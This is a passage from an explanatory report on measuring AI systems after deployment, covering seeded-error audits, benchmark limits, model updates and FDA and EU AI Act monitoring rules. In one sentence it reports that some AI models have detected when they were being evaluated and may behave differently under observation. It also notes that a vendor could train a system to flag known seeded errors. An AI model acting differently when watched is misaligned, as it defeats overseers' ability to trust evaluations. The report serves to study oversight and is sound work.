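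Audits and logs expose private information. Rao and colleagues note that activity logs may contain personal data that an organisation cannot legally share without consent. Even records without names can sometimes identify people through timestamps and details of what they did. An organisation can reduce this risk by auditing on its own systems, deleting the copied records afterwards and sharing only the resulting rates, but this makes the rates harder for outsiders to verify.

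Staff who know about seeded errors may check more carefully, which raises the measured catch rate. If the seeding continues permanently at a low, unpredictable rate, the extra care becomes part of the normal workflow and the measurement stays accurate. A one-month campaign is more misleading, because vigilance may fall once it ends. Managers should also avoid punishing individuals over the results, because that would give staff a reason to warn each other about planted cases. AI models may also behave differently under observation, and Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected when they were being evaluated. Shadow mode makes evaluation harder to detect, because the cases are live.

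People have a reason to game any measure that affects bonuses or sales. Participants in the NIST workshops raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people try to improve it. A vendor that knew the seeded errors could train its system to flag them, so it helps to keep the errors secret from vendors. Measuring checking time and false alarms also helps, because a security team could raise its catch rate by reopening everything. Neither precaution helps if the people who choose the errors benefit from a good result.

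The most serious practical problem is that some results become outdated when the model changes. The company in the example spends six months on its measurements, and its vendor may release two new models in that time. The mix of alerts, the loss from a missed attack and an analyst's hourly cost depend mainly on the company, so those figures mostly still apply. The company can estimate the new model's error frequencies by running it overnight on saved alerts that analysts have already investigated. The catch rate can also change with the model, so it has to be measured again with new seeded errors. Saved alerts become less representative as attacks and software change, so some shadow testing has to continue.

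### What benchmarks are for

Measurement in deployment can still use benchmarks, since a set of saved cases is one. Researchers disagree about which decisions a benchmark can support. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks for clinical AI should be used only to identify candidates, never to justify deployment. They write that some systems with strong benchmark results have failed in practice, while others with modest results have helped patients. They call for more prospective studies, which follow a system in use from a planned starting point.

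*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) formalizes a related argument that a benchmark can settle a decision only if every system with the same result calls for the same decision. A 2% error rate fails this test if one assistant with that rate makes minor mistakes and another makes ruinous ones. In controlled tests, prediction intervals that covered 95% of cases for the property the benchmark measured covered only 10% for a property it did not measure. In the hardest setting, the evidence settled the decision for only 45.4% of candidates, even with no benchmark error. That percentage depends on how the researchers built their tests, but the argument applies to any benchmark that leaves out something the decision depends on.

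Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* defends a more limited use of benchmarks, as a compass that shows developers whether they are improving rather than a certificate that a system is ready. The main evidence is a 2019 study by Recht and colleagues, who built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks. On one of them, ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models' ranking hardly changed. Koyejo acknowledges that training aimed at the test can distort the ranking too. A developer misled by a compass wastes a training run, while a false certificate can harm users who had no say in the measurement.

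The order can also fail when a model learns a shortcut. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs partly from the chest tubes that doctors insert to treat them. Such a model could do well on similar images but miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. The researchers want benchmarks that expose shortcuts. In *Position* (2025), Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues argue that developers can and should test whether medical benchmarks represent the clinical work they are supposed to measure.

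Rabanser and colleagues want laboratories to measure more than accuracy. An organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moved an agent from a sandbox into production, with stricter requirements for agents that work unsupervised. They warn that developers could game these scores too, and that good scores should not replace monitoring or human oversight.

Deployment data are expensive, so benchmarks are more practical for choosing among many systems. A company can test 20 models on saved cases and run only the best two in shadow mode. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that deployment results from one organisation do not easily apply to another. Hospitals could share methods, seeded errors and loss estimates, but each would still have to measure its own case mix and catch rate.

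Never accepting benchmarks as grounds for deployment would also be wasteful for low-risk tools outside medicine. Suppose a shop uses AI to write 10,000 product descriptions a year. Even if 5% contained an error and each error cost $5, the annual loss would be $2,500, far less than the $30,000 audit in the security example. A benchmark and a short trial would be enough. For a tool that recommends drug doses, Zhang and colleagues have the stronger case, because laboratory tests cannot measure the catch rate and a mistake may be irreversible.

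The choice is harder because a trial's model may be out of date by the time the results appear, as in Kenya. Richer laboratory tests take days, so an organisation can repeat them for every update. They are the best available protection against an update that makes a system worse, if the organisation has already measured how its staff use and check the outputs. If an update changes what the system is allowed to do, those measurements no longer apply and the organisation needs a new trial.

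### What regulators require or propose

Harvey (2026) reports in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US each moved more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use during 2026. Harvey cautions that this will help only if somebody enforces the monitoring and pays for it.

Much of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) thinking on monitoring appears in drafts and consultations. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes draft guidance that manufacturers should generally have a plan to monitor performance after release. MedTech Dive dates the draft to January 2025 and reports that the agency intends to finalize it. In September 2025, the FDA asked for advice on measuring real-world performance, including what should trigger a reassessment, according to Crowell & Moring. The agency acknowledged in the request that tests on past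 data and static benchmarks do not effectively predict how devices behave in changing conditions, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*.

In August 2026, the agency published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Covington (2026) explains that the agency would judge risk by what the software does, from providing information to acting autonomously, and by the consequences of relying on its output. According to Katten, a device would go through benchmark tests and then clinical confirmation before release, a process close to what Zhang and colleagues recommend. After release, manufacturers might have to monitor both their own product and the foundation model (the general-purpose model on which the device is built). Monitoring the foundation model matters because another company may update it.

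FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not binding, and it states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy changes. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that it drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice. In comments to the FDA on measurement standards, the American Hospital Association asked that monitoring not be "overly burdensome and resource-intensive", according to 24x7. The association also warned that monitoring low-risk tools could divert attention from riskier ones.

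The FDA already has a procedure for model turnover. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes certain future updates and their performance requirements, and can then make those updates without a new submission, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. The FDA has relaxed its oversight of tools whose recommendations clinicians can review independently, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. Patients' safety then depends more on how often clinicians catch errors, which hospitals would have to measure themselves.

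Some hospitals may get help measuring how AI devices perform in use. In November 2026, the nonprofit ECRI said it would work with the FDA to track that performance in hospitals, and it is looking for hospitals to help develop a framework (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, urged buyers to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline.

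The FDA's rules do not cover security teams or software companies. The NIST report by Rao and colleagues applies to AI systems in general but sets no requirements. It describes a field that lacks trusted standards for monitoring and whose practitioners are often unsure what to measure. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the published research, which suggests that researchers have neglected questions such as how people respond to AI output.

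The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release (Article 72) and report serious incidents (Article 73). But the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act, partly because technical standards were late. Under the provisional deal described in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the obligations start in December 2027 for high-risk uses such as employment and critical infrastructure, and in August 2028 for AI safety components in regulated products.

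Digital Policy Alert, however, lists August 2026 as the date for the monitoring and reporting duties for some AI in regulated products, so manufacturers of those products should check the amended law before assuming they have until 2028. The amendments also replace a planned standard template for monitoring plans with guidance from the European Commission, according to the legislative tracker BILL. Providers will have more freedom to choose what they measure, but their results may be harder to compare.
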